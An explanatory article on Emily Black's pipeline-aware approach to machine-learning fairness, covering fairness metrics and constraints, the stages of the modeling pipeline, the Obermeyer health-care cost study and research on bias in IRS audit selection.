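# Emily Black on pipeline-aware fairness in machine learning

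## What is pipeline-aware fairness, and what does it object to?

Pipeline-aware fairness is an approach to fixing machine-learning models that treat groups of people unequally. Teams look for the decisions that produced the unequal result, anywhere from the first plan for the model to its daily use, then change those decisions and test the model again. One of the approach's main advocates is Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU). In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) contrast the approach with the more common practice of picking a fairness metric (a formula that compares a model's decisions or errors across groups) and adjusting the model until the groups' results match.

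### The modeling pipeline

Most of the models come from supervised learning. A bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan starts with records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, such as income and existing debts, and a label, which in this case is whether the person repaid. A training procedure searches for a rule that predicts the label from the features with few mistakes. The bank then uses the rule to predict whether new applicants will repay.

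The modeling pipeline is the sequence of choices that produces such a working model. Black and colleagues divide it into seven stages. In *viability assessment*, before any work on data, the bank asks whether a model would improve on its loan officers and whether it has the data, staff and budget to maintain one. In *problem formulation*, it turns a loose aim into a prediction task. The bank can't measure "creditworthiness" directly, so it chooses a prediction target, a measurable stand-in such as the probability of a missed payment. It also decides which features are acceptable and which people to make predictions about. In *data collection*, it decides whose records to use, how to label them and how to link files from different sources. In *data preprocessing*, it makes the records usable, for instance by filling in or dropping incomplete ones and turning occupations into numbers.

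*Statistical modeling* is the stage most people picture, in which the bank chooses a type of model, from a simple linear formula to a neural network, and decides what counts as an error in training. In *testing and validation*, it compares candidate models on records that it kept out of training. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) also uses a loan model as its example, in which 1,000 records might be split into 600 for training, 100 for comparing candidates and 300 for the final test. *Deployment and monitoring* covers the model in use, including whether the bank decides applications by the score alone or gives it to a loan officer as advice, and who checks the results as the applicants change.

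### Three fairness metrics

Fairness metrics usually compare groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on the basis of which the law forbids discrimination. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the bank approves an applicant, Y = 1 mean that the applicant would repay, and Z be the applicant's group, A or B. Three metrics appear throughout the literature.

- Demographic parity requires equal approval rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = B).
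- Equal true positive rates, also called equality of opportunity, requires equal approval rates among those who would repay: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = B).
- Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates, that is, equal approval rates among those who would default: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, Z = B).

An invented bank with 100 applicants from each group shows how the three can disagree.

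| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 |
| ... of whom the bank approves | 48 | 32 |
| Applicants who would default | 40 | 60 |
| ... of whom the bank approves | 12 | 6 |
| Approval rate | 60/100 = 60% | 38/100 = 38% |
| True positive rate | 48/60 = 80% | 32/40 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 12/40 = 30% | 6/60 = 10% |

The bank has equal true positive rates. It fails demographic parity by 22 points, and it fails equalized odds because its false positive rates differ by 20. Nor can it repair one failure without touching the rest. To match group A's approval rate it would have to approve 22 more people from group B, where it has turned away only 8 who would repay. Even if it found all 8, the true positive rate in group B would rise to 100%, against 80% in group A, and the metric that the bank used to satisfy would now fail. (A real bank could not fill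 in the whole table, since it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.)

### Enforcing a metric

In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) sort the usual methods of enforcing fairness by when they act. Pre-processing alters the training data, for example by giving some records more weight than others. In-processing changes the training. Post-processing adjusts the model's outputs without changing the model, typically by setting a different cut-off score for each group.

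In-processing usually adds a fairness constraint to training, which requires the model to satisfy the metric. Ordinary training minimizes the errors of a model f. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) write the constrained version as minimizing P(f(X) ≠ Y) subject to |F_A(f) − F_B(f)| ≤ δ, where X is the features, F_A and F_B are the values of the chosen statistic (such as the true positive rate) in groups A and B, and δ is the largest gap the team will tolerate.

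Black and colleagues object mainly that that formula leaves out the reason for the gap. In their view, teams often choose the metric somewhat arbitrarily and impose it on a finished model, which treats a symptom. This often has little practical effect. It can reduce accuracy, because the team has intervened in the wrong place, and at worst it can widen the disparity the team meant to close.

Two cases from Suresh and Guttag show why the cause of a model's bias matters. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. Her colleague finds that his model for scoring job candidates rates women lower, but adding more records of women doesn't help. His labels are ratings by human assessors, and if the assessors marked women down, more of their ratings only repeat the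 error. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, found in experiments that collecting more data can make bias worse when the labels are biased.

A fairness constraint can also conceal the cause of unfairness. Akpinar and colleagues imagine a hospital that selects patients for a special treatment. It has no record of who needs the treatment, so it trains a model to predict health-care costs and imposes equalized odds. If a minority group has had less access to care, its members will have cost less than equally ill majority patients. The minority patients the hospital selects will then be sicker than the majority patients it selects, but the metric will look fine because the hospital computes it from costs. Akpinar and colleagues call this "an illusion of fairness".

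A fairness constraint can do active damage when the labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues consider two groups of applicants that are identical except for random errors in group B's labels. Some of group B's recorded repayers actually defaulted, so a fair model, which treats identical applicants identically, will look unfair because it approves a smaller share of B's recorded repayers than of A's. Equalizing the recorded rates would require a useless model that approves defaulters as readily as repayers.

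They tested the effect on Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, by flipping 30% of the women's labels at random. Enforcing equal true positive rates narrowed the gap between men and women from 4.7 points to 1.8. Accuracy fell from 91.62% to 88.32% for women and from 80.39% to 72.97% for men, whose labels had not been flipped.

In that experiment the metric improved while the model got worse, which supports the point about accuracy better than the point about fairness. Wang and colleagues' evidence for the point about fairness includes a constructed example in which a quarter of group B's labels are wrong. The constrained model finds exactly half of the recorded positives in each group, so it satisfies the constraint. Measured against the true labels, it finds 50% of the positives in A and 67% in B, whereas the best separate model for each group would have found them all. But a single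 model without the constraint, trained on the same pooled records, would find 100% in A and 67% in B. Compared with that model, the constraint halves the true gap, entirely by making group A worse off.

Fairness constraints do sometimes address the cause of unfairness. Blum and Stangl showed theoretically that when the data under-represent a group, an equalized-odds constraint can, under certain conditions, recover the best possible model. When Akpinar and colleagues tested this in simulations, the constraint needed a large amount of training data to do so, and it worked less well on the other kinds of bias they injected. This fits the general complaint fairly well, since a team has to identify the source of the bias before it can know whether the constraint is suitable.

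### The pipeline-aware procedure

The alternative also starts from a model with an unwelcome disparity, such as the invented bank's 22-point gap in approvals. The bank's team goes back through the pipeline and lists choices that could plausibly have contributed to the gap. Perhaps the prediction target counts one late payment as heavily as a default, or the preprocessing dropped everyone with an incomplete credit history, most of whom belonged to group B. For each choice, the team tries another option, such as a different target or a way of filling in the missing histories, then retrains the model and measures its accuracy and the gap. It repeats the search until the result is satisfactory, then keeps testing and updating the model for as long as the bank uses it.

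This procedure still requires a fairness metric, first to detect the gap and then to judge each alternative, so the disagreement among metrics remains. But the team now uses the metric to evaluate models, not as a target that training must meet. Black and colleagues see a legal advantage in this, because the team uses the protected attribute to compare models and need not let it influence any individual decision. They do not define what counts as satisfactory.

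Their description is from the perspective of an auditor, who already has a model and reasons backward from its behavior. A team building from scratch has no behavior to explain, so it first states what fairness would require of the finished system, then lists the options at each stage and avoids those that would work against that requirement. This is easier than repair, at least in principle, because the team can still change its prediction target or decide not to use a model. It is also more speculative, since the team must predict the effect of each choice before it has a model to measure.

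### Model multiplicity

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that many models can perform about equally well on a task but treat people or groups differently. They call this model multiplicity. They write that different choices at each decision along the pipeline can lead to models of practically the same accuracy. Changing those decisions to make a model fairer would be of little use if each task had one best model and every departure from it reduced accuracy.

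The invented bank's model is right about 162 of its 200 applicants, or 81%. A second model could be right about just as many while approving the same number of repayers in each group, but 8 of group A's defaulters instead of 12 and 10 of group B's instead of 6. The gap in approval rates would shrink from 22 points to 14 and the gap in false positive rates from 20 points to about 3, while the true positive rates would stay equal. A team that compared the two models only on accuracy would have no reason to prefer either, and might deploy the first by accident.

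More accurate models can differ more in their predictions. Developers often gain accuracy by moving to more flexible models, which are more sensitive to chance details of training, such as the random numbers that start the process or the exact people in the data. Black, Raghavan and Barocas prove that models must converge as their error approaches the lowest possible, but real models are far from that limit.

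Multiplicity does not guarantee that a fairer model of equal accuracy exists for a given task, or that a team will find it. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that it may not deliver its promised benefits when an institution has a fixed number of places, partly because every equally good model may rate the same qualified people as risky. Black, Raghavan and Barocas also define multiplicity for a fixed prediction target, so it covers only the choices available after problem formulation. A team that changes the target is solving a different task, so comparing accuracy before and after the change no longer settles which model is better.

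### Where the idea came from

In a paper whose final version appeared in 2021, Suresh and Guttag had already traced seven sources of harm to particular steps in a model's life cycle and argued that talk of "biased data" hides the differences among them. Black came to the subject partly through practical work. Her curriculum vitae lists a fellowship in the summer of 2020 at RegLab, a group at Stanford Law School, under Daniel Ho, later a co-author of the 2023 paper. There she worked with the US Internal Revenue Service on bias in how it selects taxpayers for audit, and she returned for a year in August 2022. The collaboration led to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, by Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022).

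That study became the central case of Black's 2022 thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *(Un)Fairness along the AI Pipeline*. She argued that changes to the pipeline, including some with no apparent connection to fairness, can make a model fairer and often reduce the trade-off between fairness and predictive performance. She also used the pipeline to extend the idea of unfairness to arbitrary decisions, such as those that a small change in training would flip. In a 2024 talk at NYU, *Pipeline-aware Approaches to Algorithmic Harms*, she gave the example of an applicant whose loan may depend on whether some unrelated person happened to be in the training set.

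In the same talk, she contrasted her approach with research that studies only a model's outcomes, and said her approach can ease some of the legal tensions around fairness work. She has since put more emphasis on obligation in her public remarks. At a 2024 event reported by Columbia's Data Science Institute, she showed how slight changes to one model made it markedly more or less discriminatory, and said there is "a proactive duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms".

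Black and colleagues "join prior calls" for the approach, and name Suresh and Guttag's framework and the sandbox tool, which Heidari, a co-author of the 2023 paper, had helped to build. They argue that a practitioner can know that the pipeline matters without knowing which of its many choices to suspect, so they ask what a team would need to carry out the approach. They had a class of graduate students try to trace harms to their causes, surveyed the research for methods that work at each stage, and drafted Pipeline Cards, a list of questions for documenting and examining the choices made along the pipeline.

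## Where does unfairness enter, and what can be done at each stage?

Black and colleagues reviewed the literature to find out what help a team can get at each stage. They searched eight conferences on machine learning, fairness and human-computer interaction, mainly from 2018 to 2022, for papers with words such as "fairness", "disparity" or "equity" in the title, abstract or keywords. They also used Google Scholar to add highly cited papers from elsewhere. Of about 1,000 papers, about 300 concerned a choice at a specific point in the pipeline.

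They sorted these papers by stage and by type of contribution. Some papers identify a source of unfairness that nobody had noticed, some offer a general technique for measuring how much a source matters, and some mitigate a source. The rest are case studies of particular models, many of which are already in use.

### Viability assessment

The first choice is whether to build a model at all. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) cite robodebt, a system the Australian government used to look for social security overpayments. It often overestimated people's debts and left them to prove the estimates wrong. Everyone it wrongly pursued had received benefits, so equalizing its errors between groups of recipients would not have made it fair.

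Black and colleagues found very little research on unfairness from this stage. Angelina Wang and three co-authors proposed a rubric for judging whether a decision should rest on a prediction, but nobody seemed to have evaluated it in practice. A team filling out the Pipeline Card has to list the alternatives to a new machine-learning system, with their benefits and drawbacks.

### Problem formulation

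A prediction target can introduce bias, as in Akpinar and colleagues' imagined hospital, which predicted costs instead of need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a real case in US health care, a commercial model that helps health systems choose patients for programs offering extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, models of this type score about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers obtained the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

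The model did not use race. Its purpose was to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues also tested the risk score against health. Let R be the score and H the number of active chronic conditions. If the score reflected need equally well in both groups, patients with the same score would be equally sick on average, so E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8. This difference did not show up in costs because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions,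 which the researchers attribute to barriers to care and worse relations with the health system. They then simulated a program without the gap by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

To test the remedy, they trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target. The table shows what each model captured in the 3% of patients it scored highest.

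| Prediction target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group. It also captured less of the spending, which matters to a hospital that runs the program partly to save money. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed only the target, to an index combining health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

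This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the gap, since the sample, features and training process stayed the same. But the researchers could find the cause only because they had a second, better measure of need. A team with several candidate measures may not need much data to compare them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a test called AEquity and reports that it could pick the least biased of the same three targets using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available.

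Black and colleagues suggest on the Pipeline Card that teams check whether their possible targets are highly correlated. That check would have missed this problem, because costs and illness are highly correlated. Teams would have found it by answering another question on the card, whether the target is equally closely related to the goal for everyone the model will score. Problem formulation also includes choosing whether to predict an amount or a yes-or-no outcome, which made a large difference in Black's work on tax audits.

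### Data collection

Combining files can lose more people from some groups than others. Suppose a lender links application forms to repayment records by surname. The records of women who changed their names on marriage will match less often, and so may those of Hispanic applicants if the two files treat multi-part surnames differently. A loading program that drops records with special characters can lose people whose names contain accents or tildes. The lender unintentionally ends up with fewer records or shorter histories for these groups.

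These examples come from the Pipeline Card, which includes the question of whether matching is equally accurate across populations. A team that knows which group each person in one of the files belongs to can check this by comparing match rates between groups. Black and colleagues found many papers that try to repair faulty data after collection, for instance by reweighting records, but fewer that improve the collection itself. The best-known exception is datasheets for datasets, a worksheet on which a dataset's creators record how they gathered it and what might be wrong with it. Black and colleagues knew of no evaluation of the worksheet in a real modeling project.

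### Data preprocessing

The quickest way to deal with incomplete records is to drop them. If a file has 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 5% of group A's records and 40% of group B's have a missing value, dropping those records leaves 950 people from A and 600 from B, so group B's share falls from 50% to 39%. The people who remain may also differ from the rest of their group, perhaps because they have had bank accounts for longer.

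Biswas and Rajan, whose work the survey covers, found that dropping rows with missing values instead of filling them in can change a model's fairness considerably. Jeanselme and colleagues found in medical data that methods of filling in missing values could produce different accuracy gaps between groups even when their overall performance was very similar. A team therefore has to try several options and compare the results by group. The card's question about whether missing data affect some groups more than others is a sensible place to start.

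Black and colleagues found no tool that both helps practitioners trace how preprocessing affects fairness and suggests remedies. *Fairness-Aware Instrumentation of Preprocessing Pipelines for Machine Learning* (2020) had already presented fair-DAGs, an open-source library that does the tracing but does not suggest remedies. It maps the flow of data through preprocessing and shows where a step distorts the make-up of protected groups. The paper appeared at a data-management workshop, outside the eight conferences that Black's team searched.

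### Statistical modeling

The team now picks a type of model, a loss function (the formula for what counts as an error) and hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as how heavily to penalize complicated rules). A choice made for another purpose can hurt a minority. For example, differentially private training limits how much any one person's record can influence the model, which tends to give small groups less weight.

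Most remedies at this stage are fairness constraints on training, but hyperparameter tuning is an exception. Islam and colleagues and Perrone and colleagues both showed that it can make models fairer without reducing accuracy. Perrone's method searches for the most accurate settings that also satisfy a chosen fairness metric, so it applies the fairness requirement to the choice of settings and not to the training itself. The penalty on complexity mattered most in Perrone's experiments, and heavier penalties made the models fairer. The matching question on the card is how well the loss function reflects the project's goals.

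### Testing and validation

Teams also choose the data and metrics they use to judge a model. One question on the card is whether the people in the test data resemble those the team will use the model on. Its example is a credit model tested in the United States for use in the United Kingdom.

Even with suitable data, a model's fairness score can depend on whom the team counts when testing it. Simson and colleagues trained models on US census data to predict which people on low incomes have public health insurance. They then scored each model in 28 ways by varying three choices: whether to compare every racial group or only the majority with everyone else, whether to test on small groups that had been dropped from training, and which of seven populations to use, such as only Los Angeles or everyone except non-citizens. The same model could get very different fairness scores, so a dishonest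 team could publish only the best one. Simson and colleagues propose computing the scores under all the plausible choices and looking at the whole range. This fills a gap in the survey, which had found no way to measure how testing choices affect fairness.

### Deployment and monitoring

After deployment, a model's score may determine a decision or only inform a person's judgment, and studies conflict on whether human review makes outcomes fairer. Green and Chen found that paid online workers who made decisions with an algorithm's help were less accurate than the algorithm alone and showed racial bias in how they used its predictions. In child welfare, by contrast, two studies found that call screeners reduced the gap between Black and white children's rates of referral for investigation.

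The doctors in the health-care case made little difference. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Random enrollment at the same rate within each band of risk scores would have produced 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have produced 26.9%. So a team can't assume that reviewers will correct a bad target.

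Black and colleagues found that work on how to divide decisions between a model and biased reviewers was largely theoretical, and they called for tests on deployed systems. Monitoring has more practical tools, such as Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which tracks common fairness metrics while a model is in use. Teams state on the card how much discretion reviewers have and what would make them shut the system down.

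### Where the research is thin

The papers that Black and colleagues classified concentrate on statistical modeling, especially mitigation. Viability assessment, problem formulation and much of deployment receive little attention. Black and colleagues suggest this may be because those stages offer less scope for new mathematics. The concentration also partly reflects how they counted, since they included papers that only impose a fairness constraint. Still, the best evidence of a large, fixable cause of unfairness comes from problem formulation, one of the neglected stages.

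Methods for measuring unfairness are scarce at every stage of the pipeline. The survey found 67 papers on measurement, but 15 of them only proposed new fairness metrics. The other 52, or 17% of the pipeline papers, offered ways to tell whether a given choice will lead to unfairness. For most choices, a team can't estimate the harm without retraining the model.

### When choices interact

Most of the papers also treat one source of unfairness as if it were the only one. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* shows through experiments that a remedy that works when it addresses the only problem can do harm when there is a second problem elsewhere. The experiments study active sampling, in which a team uses the model's uncertainty to choose which records to pay to have labeled next. Fairness-aware versions also favor records that should narrow a gap between groups.

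In one experiment, the researchers used census records to predict high incomes. They supposed the real goal was to identify people who deserved a high income, and created "true" labels by changing some women's labels from low to high until the same share of women and men had high labels. The sampler saw only the original labels. It started with 10 labeled people and chose up to 190 more. The model was more accurate for women than for men when judged by the original labels, and the gap shrank as the data grew. But it was less accurate for women when judged by the true labels, and that gap widened, because the sampler had been helping men instead of women.

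They found the same pattern with real labels for offensive tweets, but they had deliberately taken each label from the annotator most biased against African American English. Both experiments therefore show what can happen when labels are badly biased, but not how often it happens. Ordinary active sampling can also increase unfairness. In a test on synthetic data, *Fair Active Learning* (2021) reports that choosing the most uncertain records raised accuracy from 0.866 to 0.903 but also raised unfairness, measured by demographic parity, from 0.772 to 0.95. It proposes building fairness into the sampling, as the sampler in the census experiment already did.

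The choice of target also affects which features a model should use. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offenses but is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained to predict arrests will use the neighborhood to rate this person as the greater risk, which is wrong if the goal is to predict crime. They prove that, when a feature has a linear effect in the model, a team should leave it out if its correlations with the target and with the true outcome, given the other features, have opposite signs.

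They tried this on a synthetic version of the health-care data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. They kept future cost as the target but removed past costs and demographic details, which cut the features from 150 to 128. At every program size, the smaller model found more patients with serious needs and enrolled more Black patients. So a team that can't change a poor target may be able to limit the damage at another stage. But the team usually can't observe the true outcome, so it has to rely on assumptions about how that outcome relates to each feature.

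### Newer evidence

Later studies mostly agree with the survey, though they divide the subject differently. In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) classified 95 software-engineering studies and found that the work concentrated on post-processing and group fairness, with less on early stages and the root causes of bias. They also judged most of the methods far from ready for industry. The concentration on post-processing fits the survey's finding of a cluster on statistical modeling, because Black and colleagues include changes to a model's prediction process in that category.

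Practice looks similar in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025), which examined 204 public code repositories that use at least one of 13 fairness libraries. In-processing was the most common remedy, usually through fairness constraints. But the study sorts remedies only into pre-, in- and post-processing, and it covers only projects that use a fairness library, so a team that had fixed its model by choosing a better target would not appear in the results.

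Language models now write pipelines too. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten of them to write code for tasks such as credit scoring and let them choose the features. The models used sensitive attributes such as race, sex or age in about 88% of cases, compared with about 59% when asked for simple if-then rules. Llama 3.3 70B kept 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of irrelevant ones such as favorite color, so the models were not just careless about features in general. The study covers a single choice, which would fall under problem formulation or preprocessing in the survey's scheme. It also measures the use of sensitive attributes rather than unequal results, and the health-care model was biased without using race. The language models tested are older than those programmers now use.

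Another part of the study by Simson and colleagues comes closest to testing the whole pipeline. They varied nine design choices at once, including which features and groups to leave out, how to divide ages and incomes into bands, which type of model to use and where to set the cut-off. The options combine into 61,440 possible pipelines. For each one they can compute accuracy and a fairness metric (here, the gap in equalized odds between racial groups), then estimate how much each choice contributes to the variation. This can reveal interactions that one-at-a-time experiments miss. But all nine choices come after the team has chosen a target, and none concerns how people use the predictions, so the method as they applied it would not have found the problem with health-care costs.

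### The research agenda and the Pipeline Card

Black and colleagues drew five recommendations from their survey. Researchers should document the choices real teams make, connect interview studies, which identify problems, to technical work on solving them, study interactions, and fill the gaps in neglected stages and in measurement. They should also work with ethicists on how to choose among imperfect options, since a fairer model will rarely be fair in every respect. The experiment with 61,440 pipelines partly addresses the need to study interactions. Teams still have little guidance for cases where every option disadvantages someone.

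For practitioners, Black and her co-authors offered the Pipeline Card and a wiki of the methods in the survey. A team would use the card to spot a possible problem, then look in the wiki for ways to measure or reduce it. Measurement methods are scarce, so a team may recognize a risk and find nothing in the wiki to measure it with. In 2023 they described the wiki as community-maintained and the card as a first version that they were still testing with practitioners and students. They promised to report the results later. It is unclear whether they have done so, or whether anyone has kept the wiki up to date.

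## Does changing the pipeline work better than imposing a fairness constraint?

The 2022 study of US tax audits by Black and four co-authors tested both approaches on the same data. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit only a small share of tax returns, and it has used statistical models since the 1970s to help choose which ones. In 2014 it audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other income group except people with incomes near $1 million. Yet random audits showed that the share of people who understated their tax rose with income, and that the average understated amount was largest in the top tenth. The researchers asked whether newer machine-learning models would correct this mismatch or make it worse.

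### Vertical equity and the oracle

Fairness metrics mostly express horizontal equity, the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. Tax policy also relies on vertical equity, the principle that people who differ in a relevant way, in this case income, should be treated differently in a way that suits the difference. Deciding which treatment suits the difference requires a value judgment.

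The researchers used two standards. The first was monotonicity, which requires that the audit rate never fall as income rises. If taxpayers are sorted by income into ten groups of equal size, or deciles, this means P(audit | decile b) ≥ P(audit | decile b′) whenever b ≥ b′. The second was an "oracle", an imaginary model that has the true amount of tax each person failed to report and selects the largest amounts for audit first. They judged a real model's vertical equity to be better the closer its audit rates by income came to the oracle's.

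The researchers used data from 71,900 audits from 2010 to 2014 in which examiners checked randomly selected returns line by line. Data from ordinary audits would have been misleading because the IRS chooses returns it already suspects. The researchers trained their models on three quarters of the returns and tested them on the rest, weighting the results to represent all US taxpayers. Each model ranked the taxpayers, and the researchers counted the top 0.644% as audited to match the IRS's average audit rate in those years.

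Let δᵢ be the amount of tax that taxpayer i failed to report, and let aᵢ be 1 if the IRS audits that person and 0 if not. The aim is to maximize Σ aᵢδᵢ subject to Σ aᵢ ≤ 0.00644N, where N is the number of taxpayers. The IRS doesn't know δᵢ in advance, so it has to rank people by a prediction. A classification model predicts the probability of a misreport, which the study defined as P(δᵢ > $200). A regression model predicts the expected amount, E[δᵢ].

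### What the constraints did

The table gives the annual results. A fruitless audit finds no misreport above $200, and the overlap is the share of a model's audits that are also in the oracle's selection. A random forest is a flexible model that combines many decision trees. Linear discriminant analysis, a much simpler method, approximates what the IRS has historically used.

| Model | Revenue | Fruitless audits | Overlap with oracle |
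|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $29.40bn | 0% | 100% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | $6.07bn | 12.8% | 9% |
| Random forest classifier | $3.05bn | 3.5% | 0% |
| ... with demographic parity | $2.75bn | 8.0% | 8% |
| ... with equal true positive rates | $0.69bn | 12.4% | 4% |
| ... with equalized odds | $0.53bn | 13.6% | 4% |
| ... with monotonicity | $3.00bn | 4.0% | 1% |
| Random forest regression | $10.22bn | 23.3% | 23% |

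The random forest classifier rarely selected someone who hadn't misreported, but it concentrated audits on the lower-middle and middle of the income range and left out the top fifth. Misreports by high earners are harder to predict, so a model that ranks people by their predicted probability of misreporting tends to rank high earners lower. Linear discriminant analysis made more mistakes, but it brought in twice as much revenue and selected high earners for audit more often than low earners.

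The researchers then imposed three standard metrics during training: demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equalized odds, with the income deciles as the groups. Equal true positive rates and equalized odds moved some audits up the income scale but cut revenue by about 77% and 83%, respectively. Neither constraint produced the equality it required in the audits themselves. The model with equal true positive rates flagged between 97.9% and 99.6% of misreporters in every decile across all its predictions on the training data, but the audits it would have selected in the test data caught only 0.9% to 3.4% of them, depending on the decile. The model with demographic parity flagged about 35% to 37% of every decile, but its audits reached almost nobody in the top four deciles.

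The constraints failed because they applied to the model's yes-or-no predictions for everyone, while the audits depended only on who was at the very top of the ranking. The constrained models also had smaller training samples, but that doesn't explain the lost revenue, because an unconstrained forest trained on a sample of the same size brought in $3.19 billion. Adjusting the outputs after training mostly changes borderline predictions, so for demographic parity and equal true positive rates it didn't change the audits in each decile.

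Imposing monotonicity directly on the list of people to audit cost much less, reducing revenue by only $50 million. The resulting list had the same audit rate in every decile from the fourth up.

### Predicting the amount

The pipeline change was to predict how much a person had misreported instead of whether they had. For example, one taxpayer might have a 90% chance of owing an extra $500, and another a 30% chance of owing an extra $20,000. A classifier would rank the first taxpayer higher, but a regression model would rank the second higher because the expected amount is $6,000 (0.3 × $20,000) rather than $450 (0.9 × $500). A hundred audits of people like the second would bring in about $600,000, compared with $45,000 for people like the first, but about 70 of them would find nothing, compared with 10.

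In the real data, regression shifted audits toward high earners. Even without a fairness constraint, its audit rates rose almost steadily with income and came close to the oracle's. It collected more than three times as much as the classifier and about two thirds more than linear discriminant analysis.

A classifier can get a similar result if only larger sums count as misreports. When the researchers raised the threshold from $200 to $10,000, the audits selected by the random forest classifier collected $10.1 billion and fell almost exclusively on high earners, though many more audits were fruitless. A $5,000 threshold increased the focus on low earners, so a team would have to test several thresholds.

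This is good evidence for looking at the prediction target first, but the comparison was uneven. The regression model predicts something almost identical to revenue, whereas the classifier's target rewards avoiding fruitless audits. The researchers added their constraints to the classifier and did not report a constrained regression model. A team whose target already matches its aim could not expect such a large gain from changing the target.

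### What the audits cost

The regression model's audits would cost about $500 million a year. The researchers estimate that the IRS spent an average of $125 million a year on audits from 2010 to 2014, counting only examiners' time. Nearly a quarter of the model's audits would also be fruitless, burdening people who have paid what they owe.

When the researchers limited spending to $125 million instead of limiting the number of audits, regression lost its advantage. They went down each model's ranking until the money ran out. Regression brought in $2.2 billion and classification $3.7 billion, because the audits selected by regression cost more, so the budget covered fewer of them.

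An agency that wants the most revenue from a fixed audit budget would rank people by expected return per dollar spent on the audit. Ranking this way raised revenue to $19.0 billion with the classifier and $21.1 billion with regression, but under every model it sent audits almost only to low earners. Audits in the top income decile can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. Part of this difference is a policy choice, since the IRS audits many low earners by mail and treats a failure to reply as an admission.

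Later evidence casts doubt on whether auditing the poor pays best. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, used the IRS's internal accounts for the same tax years. They found that an extra dollar spent auditing people above the 90th income percentile yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median.

The 2022 researchers did not have the IRS's models or full procedures, so they could not say what caused the actual pattern of audits. Their version of the historical method did not reproduce the actual spike in audits at the bottom of the income range. That spike almost disappeared when they left out people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit and had little or no business income. The credit goes to low- and moderate-income workers, and if it exceeds the tax they owe, the IRS pays them the difference.

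### Race and the choice of target

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighborhoods and checked the method against records of self-reported race. They estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the disparity came from a racial gap in audit rates among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit.

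The IRS's main program for auditing these claimants looked for overclaimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. The researchers used the random audits to simulate programs with other targets, keeping the number of audits the same.

| Basis for choosing claimants to audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
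| Predicted unpaid tax of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True unpaid tax of all kinds (oracle) | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The two targets direct audits toward different kinds of misreporting. Wrongly claiming a child can produce a large overclaim, and Black claimants made that error more often (on 26.6% of returns, against 16.3% for other claimants). One likely reason is that someone who lives with a partner generally can't claim the partner's child unless the couple is married, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. The largest unpaid sums came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

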